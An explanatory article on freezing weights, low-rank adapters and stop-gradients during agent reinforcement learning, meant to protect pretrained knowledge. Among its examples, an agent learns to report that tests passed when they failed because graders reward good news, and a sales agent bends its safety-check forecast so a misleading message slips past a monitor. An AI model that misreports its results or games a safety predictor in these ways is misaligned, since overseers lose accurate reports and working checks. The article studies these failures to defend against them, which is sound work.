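# Restricting Trainable Parameters in Agent Reinforcement Learning to Protect Pretrained Knowledge

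## Prediction, policy and reward in one network

Many AI agents begin as a large neural network that has learned to predict text or images. Developers then train the network further with rewards to complete tasks such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. Restricting the trainable parameters means letting this later stage change only part of the agent. Developers may freeze most of the network, train only a small added adapter, or stop the training signal before it reaches the parts that predict. They hope the agent will learn to act without losing or distorting its existing knowledge of the world.

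### Two kinds of training

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a score called the loss measures how badly the network did. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Freezing a weight means leaving it out of these updates.

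During pretraining, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's pretrained knowledge is whatever it learns this way, including grammar, chemistry and how people behave in arguments.

Reinforcement learning has no correct next token to compare with. The agent acts, something happens, and a person or a program scores the result. The part or function of the agent that chooses actions is its policy, written π_θ(a | h): the probability of action a after history h, given weights θ. Training tries to raise J(θ), the average reward R over whole runs τ of the task, and the basic method follows the policy gradient:

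$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

The algorithm runs the task, works out for each action the change in weights that would have made it more probable, and multiplies that change by the run's reward. Actions from runs with high rewards become more likely. Most practical versions first subtract a typical reward from the run's reward, so that actions from worse-than-average runs become less likely.

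Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* distinguishes the two kinds of training by where the gradient comes from. A predictor gets its gradient directly from the observed outcome, which shows what the forecast should have been. An actor gets a reward only for what it did, and that reward doesn't show what other actions would have earned or which of the actor's own actions earned it. The policy gradient credits every action that came before the reward and lets the mistakes average out, which works but gives a noisy signal.

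Developers often add a leash. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p has moved from another, q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model puts 90% on one and 10% on the other, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a KL constraint against a reference policy as a standard part of language-model reinforcement learning, used to prevent degenerate solutions. Such a penalty keeps outputs near the reference on the text that comes up in training, but any of the model's weights can still change.

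### Where the predictor sits

A predictor is any part of an agent that estimates what is true or what will happen. A world model is a predictor of the results of the agent's own actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model for text environments as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. Given a webpage and a click on a link, for example, it describes the page that would load. Agents differ in how the predictor is connected to the policy, and this connection determines what a restriction on training can protect.

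**A separate module.** *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the weights of the policy, π_θ, and the world model, W_φ. An agent built this way can use the world model to predict an action's result before taking it. Li and colleagues count a frozen language model that answers prompts, a network trained only on transitions, and ordinary program code as world models. In principle, the world model is simple to shield from reward training, since the training program can use reward to update θ and leave φ unchanged.

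Some agents combine a pretrained backbone, the large network to which developers attach new parts, with a new action module. The clearest case is in robotics, where a vision-language-action model takes a network that already relates images to text and adds an "action expert", a smaller module that outputs continuous motor commands. The expert starts from random weights and takes the backbone's internal activations as input, so gradients from its errors flow back into the backbone unless something blocks them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a related design in which one shared representation feeds both an action predictor and a model of the environment's dynamics. If action training changes the shared representation, it also changes the input to the dynamics model.

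A chatbot or coding agent usually uses one language model as both predictor and policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's policy as its probability distribution over next tokens, the distribution that pretraining produced. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts two views of the model: as a generative model fitted to samples of text, and as a decision-maker whose action is the next token.

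A model's output probability can be judged as a forecast of text or as part of a policy, and the standards differ. Suppose the text so far is "I ran the tests and they all", and the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.7. The forecast is right if about seven in ten such passages continue that way. When the model acts as an agent, 0.7 is also how often it will write "passed", and the policy is judged only by the reward that follows. If users reward good news, the policy gradient pushes the probability towards 1, whether or not the tests passed.

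An agent's transcript also contains text that the agent did not write, such as error messages and search results. The language model predicts this text with the same weights it uses to choose actions, so it is also a world model. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) and *Model What Matters* (2026) both use this by combining the usual reinforcement learning loss with a loss for predicting the environment's next response. In each paper, the two losses update the same model.

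*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that acting and forecasting compete when they share weights. It compared base language models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting text, even text from chat datasets, and further training on the test domains did not close the gap. The paper suggests that this is because an agent writing a long answer has to make its own next steps predictable, while a forecaster of arbitrary documents has to preserve real uncertainty. The study compared finished models and did not include any trained with some weights frozen, so it cannot show which weight changes made prediction worse.

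### How separate can a policy and a world model be?

Drawing a box around the predictor does not guarantee that all the predicting happens inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a policy from which an outsider can compute an approximate world model. Their procedure offers the agent either-or goals and watches which option it pursues. The choice carries information about which outcome is more achievable, and enough such choices pin down the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, an agent that handles goals of up to n steps with failure rate δ (relative to the best possible agent) yields an estimate whose error is at most

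$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, and it requires n to be greater than 1. The same paper proves that the policy of an agent that optimises only the immediate next step need not reveal anything useful about the transition probabilities.

Freezing an explicit world model shields it from reward, but a competent policy trained beside it will still encode a second, implicit world model that reward does shape. Even when the policy is competent, this implicit model can be inaccurate about rare transitions, where accuracy may matter most. With n = 51 and no failures, the error bound is 10 percentage points for a transition with a 50% probability. For a transition with a 1% probability, it is about 2 points, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may never have to learn some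 rare transitions, and rare transitions include some of the accidents that safety rules are meant to prevent.

Researchers still disagree about how good a world model an agent learns from reward alone. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes two views. One is that an agent that learns a good policy also learns a good internal model. The other is that training on reward discards whatever the policy doesn't need. The error bound partly supports both views.

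### Why shield the predictor

The practical reason to restrict trainable parameters is to keep the network's broad pretrained knowledge. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead. During training, gradients from its action expert, a module that started untrained, had flowed into the pretrained backbone. Driess and colleagues presume that interference from these gradients had harmed the model's ability to follow language. The training was supervised, on recorded robot behaviour, and the backbone was free to change. The result shows that such a module can damage a pretrained network, but not that training on reward does the same damage.

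The safety reason is that applying a rule can require prediction. To follow "do not deceive", for example, the agent (or a check placed around it) has to predict what the reader will believe after seeing its message. A list of banned sentences would not be enough, because a true sentence can mislead and an obvious joke can be false without deceiving anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a check of this general form, in which a predictor without goals, called Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates a safety specification. The system blocks the action if that probability is too high.

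Suppose reward also trains the predictor in a sales agent. The agent drafts a message, the predictor gives a 40% chance that the buyer will come away with a false belief, and the limit is 10%. The check blocks the message, the sale falls through and the agent earns no reward. Training can raise the reward by making the message more honest, or by lowering the forecast for the same message from 40% to 5%. In the second case, the misleading message is sent even though the rule and the limit haven't changed. This is especially easy when one language model both forecasts and acts, because the forecast is itself a string of tokens. The policy gradient treats those tokens as actions and reinforces whichever forecast came before the reward.

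Steven Byrnes calls the general problem wishful thinking. In the essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, he imagines a human brain in which, after any bad event, one learning rule edits every synapse to make that event less likely. Ned, who has this brain, goes camping and wakes to find a huge spider running at him. Afterwards camping appeals to him less, as the designer intended. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. As a solution, Byrnes cites Demski's description of a two-tier agent, in which reward trains the instrumental part, which chooses actions, but never the epistemic part, which forms beliefs.

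Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their setup, the predictor is trained on a fixed dataset and the effects of its answers never feed back into training, which they call "consequence-invariant" training. A dangerous predictor, in their sense, would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that the probability of training one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized networks at any given training loss, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. Rewarding outcomes could make C large, because training would then select for the coordinated errors.

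The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that C and R are small rests on a plausible argument rather than a proof. The design also depends on a data-processing stage that the paper specifies only as a list of requirements, and it differs greatly from freezing an ordinary language model. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people would write, including lies and errors, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that whether someone would say X is a different question from whether X is true. Freezing such a model prevents reward training from changing its predictions, but it also preserves the model's existing mistakes.

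Demski had doubts about the two-tier design because an agent with limited computing power needs practical concerns to influence what it predicts, and any such influence could corrupt the predictor. A commenter on the essay accepted that a sufficiently capable and determined policy would corrupt the predictor through any channel, and proposed allowing the policy limited influence, such as over where to look and what to read, while making outright corruption difficult.

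Even when some parameters are frozen, the agent's beliefs may still shift through the adapter that does learn or through the inputs the policy selects. Freezing parameters can also reduce performance. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone completely and trained only the new robot-specific weights, using recorded behaviour and no reward, performance was 0%.

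## Two ways reward training can damage what a model knows

Reward training can make a model's predictions worse, either by accident or because the worse predictions earn more reward. The accidental kind is called forgetting, when a model gets worse at earlier tasks after training on new ones. Suppose a developer rewards a language model for fixing bugs, and afterwards it translates Portuguese worse than before. The updates that improved its bug fixes also changed weights it used for translation, even though the reward had nothing to do with Portuguese.

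Reward-driven distortion is a change that the training objective favours even though it makes the model's predictions less accurate. The same model might come to overestimate how often its patches will pass the tests, because the people grading its reports prefer confident ones.

We can distinguish forgetting from distortion by imagining that the old prediction is restored and the rest of the model is unchanged. If the model had only forgotten, its reward would stay the same. If the reward fell, the change was a distortion, and further training would push the prediction back to the wrong value.

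Forgetting and distortion can both lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which one occurred. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, RLHF models predicted text worse than their base models, which could be forgetting. The paper attributes the drop to an agent's need to make its next steps predictable, which would make it distortion.

### Why a remedy for one may not cure the other

One remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, mixing some of the old training data into the new. A modest amount may be enough to preserve good Portuguese, because the bug-fixing reward doesn't penalize it. To correct a distortion, rehearsal has to outweigh the reward that reinforces it. The rehearsed data may also not cover the distorted prediction, since the pretraining data contain no record of whether this agent's patches pass.

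The KL penalty has a similar limit, and here the mathematics is exact. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that when training maximises reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model π₀, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where x is a whole output and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities that pretraining gave them. At this optimum, then, the model loses no distinction to which the reward is indifferent, at least on the kinds of prompt that training covers.

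Even with the penalty, training can change the relative probabilities of outputs with different rewards. Suppose the pretrained model reports "passed" 30% of the time, which is the true rate, and "failed" 70% of the time. Graders give 1 for "passed" and 0 for "failed". With β = 1, the optimal policy reports "passed" 54% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.99% of the time. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for false reports. Korbak and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

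Remedies for distortion can also fail to prevent forgetting. The obvious remedy is to avoid training the predictor on reward, but this would not have helped the robot that picked up trash instead of a spoon, because it had learned from recorded behaviour without reward. Ordinary interference apparently damaged its backbone.

Measuring how much training has changed a model doesn't separate the two problems either. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the average KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. But this divergence also rises when training corrects a mistake. Retesting the model on the old tasks, as studies of adapters do, is more direct.

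### A risky act and a belief that bends

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a framework in which distortion appears even when nothing else is wrong. The algorithm chooses actions by assuming that every step succeeded and using Bayes' rule to infer what the agent probably did. Success at each step is a yes-or-no variable, and the probability of "yes" is exp(r), where the reward r is zero or negative. A reward of 0 makes success certain, and a reward of −10 makes it about 0.005% likely.

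But Bayes' rule also updates the probabilities of outcomes. Imagine a risky act that works with probability 0.2, for a reward of 0, and otherwise fails, for a reward of −10. A safe act always gives −2. If the assumption of success can change beliefs about outcomes, Levine's formula scores the risky act at

$$\log\big(0.2\,e^{0}+0.8\,e^{-10}\big)\approx -1.61$$

which beats −2. The agent's belief that the risky act will work, given the assumed success, is

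$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\,e^{-10}}\approx 99.98\%$$

If the outcome probabilities stay at their true values, the score is the ordinary average, 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−10) = −8, and the safe act scores much higher.

In this framework the agent picks each act with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With bent beliefs it takes the risky act about 60% of the time and gets an average reward of −5.6, compared with about 0.25% and about −2.0 with fixed beliefs. A larger penalty for failure doesn't help the agent with bent beliefs. If the penalty were a million instead of 10, the risky act would still score −1.61, because the calculation gives almost no weight to failure.

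Levine interprets the error as an agent that assumes it has some control over its luck and incurs a penalty, measured as a KL divergence, for departing from the true probabilities. Here the penalty is about 1.61, but the departure removes nearly all of an expected loss of 8. Levine corrects the error by freezing the dynamics, so the outcome probabilities must equal the true ones and only the policy may change.

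This case is the clearest argument for not letting reward training change a predictor, because it has no other source of error. The agent starts with the exact probability, the reward is what the designer intended, and no weights interfere with one another. The two calculations differ only in whether training can change the agent's beliefs about outcomes.

The argument needs several assumptions. The outcome has to be uncertain, since an act with only one possible result leaves no belief for training to distort. The rewards also have to be large enough. If they were all divided by 100, belief in success would rise only from 20% to about 21.6%, and the agent would choose the safe act. Finally, the fixed beliefs have to be right. If a frozen predictor wrongly gave the risky act a 90% chance of success, the act would score −1 and the agent would take it.

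Most importantly, the same objective has to train both the actions and the beliefs. Reward does not directly shape a world model that learns only from observed transitions, although a policy can still learn to take advantage of the model's accidental errors, which *RENEW* (2026) calls model exploitation. It also has to be possible to keep the beliefs fixed while the policy learns, which is hard when one network computes both.

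The same mistake can occur without reinforcement learning. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines models that learn, by supervised training on recorded runs, which action usually accompanied a given total reward. When a user asks such a model for a high total in a gambling task, it copies gamblers who got lucky, even with infinite training data. The paper proposes conditioning instead on quantities that don't depend on the environment's luck, such as the expected reward.

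### Text that the agent did not write

Developers of language agents already do something close to holding the dynamics fixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, recommends using a mask to exclude environment text, such as search results, from the loss. *VAGEN* (2025), a method for training agents that take in images, uses such a mask.

Without the mask, an agent whose payments sometimes go through would learn to predict "payment accepted" more often than it happens. The mask removes this direct pressure, but training on the action tokens can still change those predictions because both use the same weights.

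A developer can instead train the model to predict the environment's text, so that the target is what actually happened, but the loss can still favour overconfidence. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, so that unpredictable fragments have less influence. For an event that happens 70% of the time, the average of −log p is smallest when the model predicts 70%, while the average of 1 − p is smallest when it predicts 100%. The method also stops training on tokens that the model already predicts confidently, which limits the damage.

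Prediction losses can also hurt task performance. *Model What Matters* reports that a method that predicted every observation alongside reward training was unstable in some settings and sometimes did worse than reward training alone.

### Training the world model for reward

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) gave the policy and the world model a single objective because a more accurate world model doesn't always produce a better policy. A few small errors may fall where they matter. Their method trains both parts to produce runs that earn a high return (total reward) and look real to a classifier, which learns to tell real transitions from the model's. They used no pretrained backbone, and both parts were free to change.

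The world model does become optimistic. In their theory, the best world model for this objective gives each run τ the probability

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}$$

where p is the true probability and R is the return, which must be positive. If success has a true probability of 20% and returns 10, while failure returns 1, the model gives success a probability of 71%.

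The experiments also showed this optimism. In a 10-by-10 grid where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. In a simulated robot task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the gripper before the gripper touched it. The theory predicts no optimism in that task, because its physics is deterministic. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the optimism to the network's limited capacity, which makes predictable physics look random.

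The optimism was useful. In the grid, the agent learned faster than an agent with the correct model. On four robot manipulation tasks, a scaled-up version beat a standard method that trains its world model for accuracy, and it roughly matched that method on three locomotion tasks.

In the theory, the policy is penalized for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality, which keeps the optimism from inflating the agent's estimate of its own success. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with this penalty and a perfect classifier, the joint objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. In the scaled-up version, the penalty discouraged exploration, so they dropped it from the policy's reward and lost the guarantee.

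They also compared their method with VMBPO, an earlier method whose objective has the same log-of-an-average-exponential form as Levine's optimistic score. In a three-state test, one state gave slightly more reward, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. The agent trained with VMBPO still learned to go there, taking the kind of gamble Levine described, and received less reward than it would have in the calmer state.

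There is a serious argument for some optimism in a world model, because an agent that fits the model only to its own experience can be right about the actions it takes and wrong about those it avoids, with no reason to try them. To counter this, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, sent a weak reward gradient into the world model of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent that practises inside its own predictions. Again, neither part was frozen.

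Over 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 97% to 153% on a scale where 100% is human performance. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of that rise, and on Krull the median run got worse. The evidence is better on some tasks with rare rewards, where exploration is the main difficulty. The optimism term's weight has to be small. The main experiments used 0.0001, and a weight of 0.1 badly hurt performance. In the older theory behind the method, the weight must also shrink towards zero as data accumulate so that the model ends up accurate, but Mete and colleagues kept it constant.

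Accepting a slightly optimistic world model may be reasonable for a developer who only wants a higher score, but it is a bad choice if a safety check relies on the same model's forecasts.

### Language drift

In language models, reward training can also change how the model writes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer. The model writes out a chain of thought first, and the reward ignores it. They define the language drift of a model π as

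$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where P_human is the unknown distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt x.

They prove that drift under this kind of training has no finite bound. The proof uses a model that always gives the best answer, but only after the reasoning text that people would be least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the original never lowers the expected reward, but the drift grows without limit. Drift under supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions does have a finite bound, because the loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

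The result concerns what training permits, and Sullivan and Koller say that reward training need not cause much drift and that a supervised run can drift further than a reward-trained one on the same task. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With that penalty and a reward between 0 and 1, Korbak's formula implies that the optimum's drift exceeds the pretrained model's by at most 1/β.

They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. But drift can come entirely from the answers, so this does not prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance. If people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time has a drift of 0.04 from its answers alone, even if every word of its reasoning stays the same. At 99.9999% the drift is 2.26, and it goes to infinity as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

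Sullivan and Koller reply that this still counts as drift. If a model writes the reasoning that usually leads people to a wrong answer on a hard problem, but then gives the right answer, its words no longer mean what they did. They may be right, but the theorem does not show how much reward a model loses under a given limit, and they have not yet tested it. They do cite evidence from the development of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, where a language-specific penalty made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

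Their experiments test whether drift occurs. They trained three small base models on grade-school maths problems, using reinforcement learning for some runs and supervised fine-tuning for others, with five random seeds for each combination. They do not describe freezing any weights or using adapters. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and had other small models predict the final answer from each fragment without seeing the question.

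For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The area between the two legibility curves was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, and the gap remained between checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen, the area was only 0.02. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. That fits the results, but with three models and one dataset, some other difference between Qwen and the other two could also explain them.

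### Wording and belief

Odd wording doesn't necessarily reflect a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a reward-trained Llama model was asked how many jewels Siobhan has if she has 2 fewer than Aaron's 25. It wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. In another, it had to apply a 30% discount to a $100 dog-grooming bill. It called the $100 the cost of the dog but still arrived at $70. Both chains of thought contain false statements if read literally, but the correct answers suggest that the model was using the words and symbols in its own way.

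Reward training can also lead a model to assert something false in ordinary English. The fragment test would not flag "All the tests passed" when the tests had failed, because the sentence is still legible. The drift formula would not single it out either, since KL divergence counts unusual phrases, false claims and corrected errors alike as departures from human text. A grader who prefers good news rewards such false reports, whereas a program that checks maths answers rewards correct ones, so the model's final answers can become more accurate while its reasoning becomes harder to read.

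To find out which kind of change has occurred, a developer has to check the model's claims against the facts and ask for the same fact in another setting. If the Llama model answers −23 when asked directly for 2 minus 25, it can still do the arithmetic and only its notation has changed.

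## Freezing, low-rank adapters and stopped gradients

Levine's correction holds the outcome probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. In a real network, a developer has to enforce this by freezing weights, training a small adapter alongside frozen weights, or blocking the gradient at a chosen point in the calculation.

### Freezing

Frozen weights keep exactly the same values throughout training. Setting a weight's gradient to zero doesn't always freeze it, because many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step unless the developer excludes that weight.

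The simplest choice is to freeze the whole backbone. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, where a language model controls a simulated household robot. They replaced the layer that turns the model's activations into words with a new module that picks one of 70 skills, such as grasping an apple. A frozen vision encoder processes the camera images, and a small new network converts its output into vectors that the language model accepts in place of words. Reinforcement learning trained only the two new parts. Szot and colleagues froze the language model because fine-tuning can destroy its ability to reason in language. On 1,000 unseen tasks, the robot succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 25% for a policy built on an LSTM, an older kind of network.

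Gradients can still pass through frozen weights. In this robot, the small image network feeds into the frozen language model, so the training program has to trace the reward back through the language model to calculate how the image vectors should change. This calculation uses the frozen weights without altering them, so training on the reward changes part of the language model's input but not the model itself.

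Developers can also train or freeze the output head, the final layer that turns activations into an answer, separately from the backbone below it. If only a new head is trained, the backbone still produces the same activations for the same input. Szot and colleagues could recover the original language model exactly by putting its word layer back and giving it text. If a developer instead freezes the old head and trains the backbone, the head receives different activations, and any answer may change.

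Developers can also freeze chosen layers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced low-rank adapters, includes a supervised baseline that updates only the last two layers of GPT-2. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes freezing the model's indexer during reinforcement learning. The indexer selects the 2,048 earlier positions most relevant to the current one. The developers wanted to speed up training and keep the indexer stable, and they did not list protecting knowledge as a reason.

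*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze none, 25%, 50% or 75% of the layers in forecasting models that had already been trained with supervised learning. It then trained the remaining layers with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several outputs for the same input. The paper reports that freezing at least half of the encoder layers worked best, but the effect is tiny. The scores lie between about 0.1 and 0.2, and the four settings differ by at most 0.003 on any one measure.

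### Low-rank adapters

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in, where r is the rank. For an input x, the layer computes Wx plus (α/r)B(Ax), where α is a constant. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output.

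For example, a 2-by-2 matrix W that returns its input unchanged could have an adapter with rank 1, α = 1, A = (1, −1) and B equal to the column (0.1, 0). The input (1, 0) then gives (1.1, 0), but (1, 1) still gives (1, 1), because A computes the difference between the two entries, which is zero here. A rank-1 adapter can respond to only one feature of its input and change the output along only one line, and each extra unit of rank adds another feature and another line.

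The factor 1/r makes the size of the early updates independent of the rank. BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, so dividing by r gives their average. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the learning curve at the start of training is the same at every rank. It uses α = 32, so an adapter of rank 16 has a scale of 32/16 = 2.

Before training, Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, and the adapted model starts out computing exactly what the base model computes. Setting A to zero as well would prevent any learning. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W', the gradients for the two small matrices are

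$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

In a low-rank adapter, the gradient of each matrix, A or B, depends on the other matrix, so if both started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero. If B starts at zero and A starts with random values, the first step changes only B, and A can learn from the second step on.

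A rank-r adapter for an m-by-n matrix has (m + n)r trainable parameters instead of mn (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). A 4096-by-4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-16 adapter has (4096 + 4096) × 16 = 131,072, or less than 1% as many. At rank 2,048, the adapter has as many parameters as the matrix, so there is no saving. How high the rank needs to be for reinforcement learning has to be determined by experiment.

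An adapter's rank limits what it can change. Hu and colleagues point out that full-rank adapters on every weight matrix, with the bias terms trained too, have roughly the same expressive power as full fine-tuning. At full rank, (α/r)BA could equal −W, which would cancel the layer's pretrained matrix. The frozen weights would keep their original values but would no longer affect the output.

Switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly. Developers often merge the adapter into W so that the model runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA later recovers W, but rounding can make the result inexact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 rounds back to 1, and then subtracting 0.003 gives about 0.996. Keeping the adapter separate or saving a copy of the base model preserves the original weights.

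### Stop-gradients

A stop-gradient acts on a value inside the calculation. *Flexible and Efficient Surrogate Gradient Modeling with Forward Gradient Injection* (2024) gives the definition in two lines:

$$\mathrm{sg}(x)=x,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(x)}{\partial x}:=0$$

When the network computes an answer, sg passes x along unchanged. When the training program works backwards from the loss, it treats x as a constant, so nothing that produced x receives a gradient along that path. In PyTorch, this operation is called `detach()`.

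Suppose a repair firm's agent has two modules with one weight each. The predictor multiplies a job's size by u to forecast how many days the job will take. The policy multiplies the forecast by a safety margin v and quotes the result to the customer. At the start, u = 2 and v = 3, so for a job of size 1 the forecast is 2 days and the quote is 6 days. Such jobs actually take 2.5 days, but reward is highest for a quote of 4 days. Training minimizes the loss ½(quote − 4)².

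The slope of this loss with respect to the quote is 6 − 4 = 2. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is 2 × 2 = 4 and the gradient for u is 2 × 3 = 6. With a step size of 0.05, the margin falls from 3 to 2.8 and the forecast falls from 2 days to 1.7. The forecast was already too low, and training on reward has made it worse. If training continues, the forecast settles at about 1.5 days.

If the policy reads sg(forecast) instead, the quote is still 6 and the gradient for v is still 4, but the gradient for u is zero. The forecast stays at 2 days, and the margin falls until it also reaches 2, which produces the 4-day quote. Most reinforcement learning differentiates the log-probability of the chosen action rather than the reward, but that gradient also runs back from the policy into the predictor, and a stop-gradient blocks it at the same place.

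A stop-gradient blocks gradients only along the path where it is placed, so another loss can still change u. Suppose the developer also trains the predictor on actual outcomes, with the loss ½(forecast − 2.5)². The forecast then rises to 2.5 days and the margin settles at 1.6. Freezing u would have preserved the original error.

With this second loss, the forecast would end up at 2.5 days even without the stop-gradient, because the margin can adjust until both losses are zero. But if the firm fixed the margin at 3, the forecast would settle at 1.45 days. In this example, reward permanently distorts the forecast only when the policy can't earn the full reward by changing its own weights.

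*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) places stop-gradients inside the attention layers through which a robot's action module reads the backbone, so the loss on continuous motor commands sends no gradient to the backbone. The backbone still learns from two other losses, one on the text of the next subtask and one on the actions encoded as tokens. All of the training is supervised and uses recorded robot behaviour.

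**Modules in front of the predictor.** Freezing can also allow changes that a stop-gradient on the forecast would block. Suppose the developer freezes u, but a trainable module in front of the predictor measures the size of the job. The gradient passes through the frozen predictor to this module. One gradient step of the same size cuts the measurement from 1 to 0.4, and the forecast falls to 0.8 days even though u hasn't changed.

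**What training optimizes.** Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, call the resulting update a semi-gradient, because it differentiates only some of the places where the weights appear. Such an update may not be the gradient of any loss, and training can then circle without making progress. *Smooth markets* (2020) gives a small example with two weights:

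$$f = w_1\,\mathrm{sg}(w_2)-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

Ordinary differentiation would give w₂ a gradient of w₁ − εw₂, but the stop-gradient leaves only −εw₂. The repair firm's agent does not have this problem, because the forecast settles independently of the margin, and the margin then adjusts to it. Shen and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms also routinely use stop-gradients.

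A stop-gradient needs a boundary between predictor and policy, and a chatbot that uses the same network to forecast and act doesn't have one. A developer could put the stop-gradient partway up the network, but reward would still train the layers above it, which turn activations into both forecasts and actions.

### What stays fixed

The table assumes that reward trains a policy that reads the predictor's output, and that the developer applies one restriction at a time.

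| | Freezing the whole predictor | LoRA inside the predictor | Stop-gradient on the predictor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the base weights change? | No | No, unless the developer merges the adapter | Not because of reward, but other losses can change them |
| Can the network's outputs on old inputs change? | Yes, if trainable parts come before or after the predictor | Yes | Yes: reward changes the policy's outputs, and other losses can change the predictor's |
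| Do reward gradients reach the predictor? | They can pass through it, but they don't update it | Yes, and they train the adapter | No |
| Can the developer restore the original predictor exactly? | Yes, by removing the new parts | Yes, by switching off an unmerged adapter | Only from a saved copy, if other losses have trained it |

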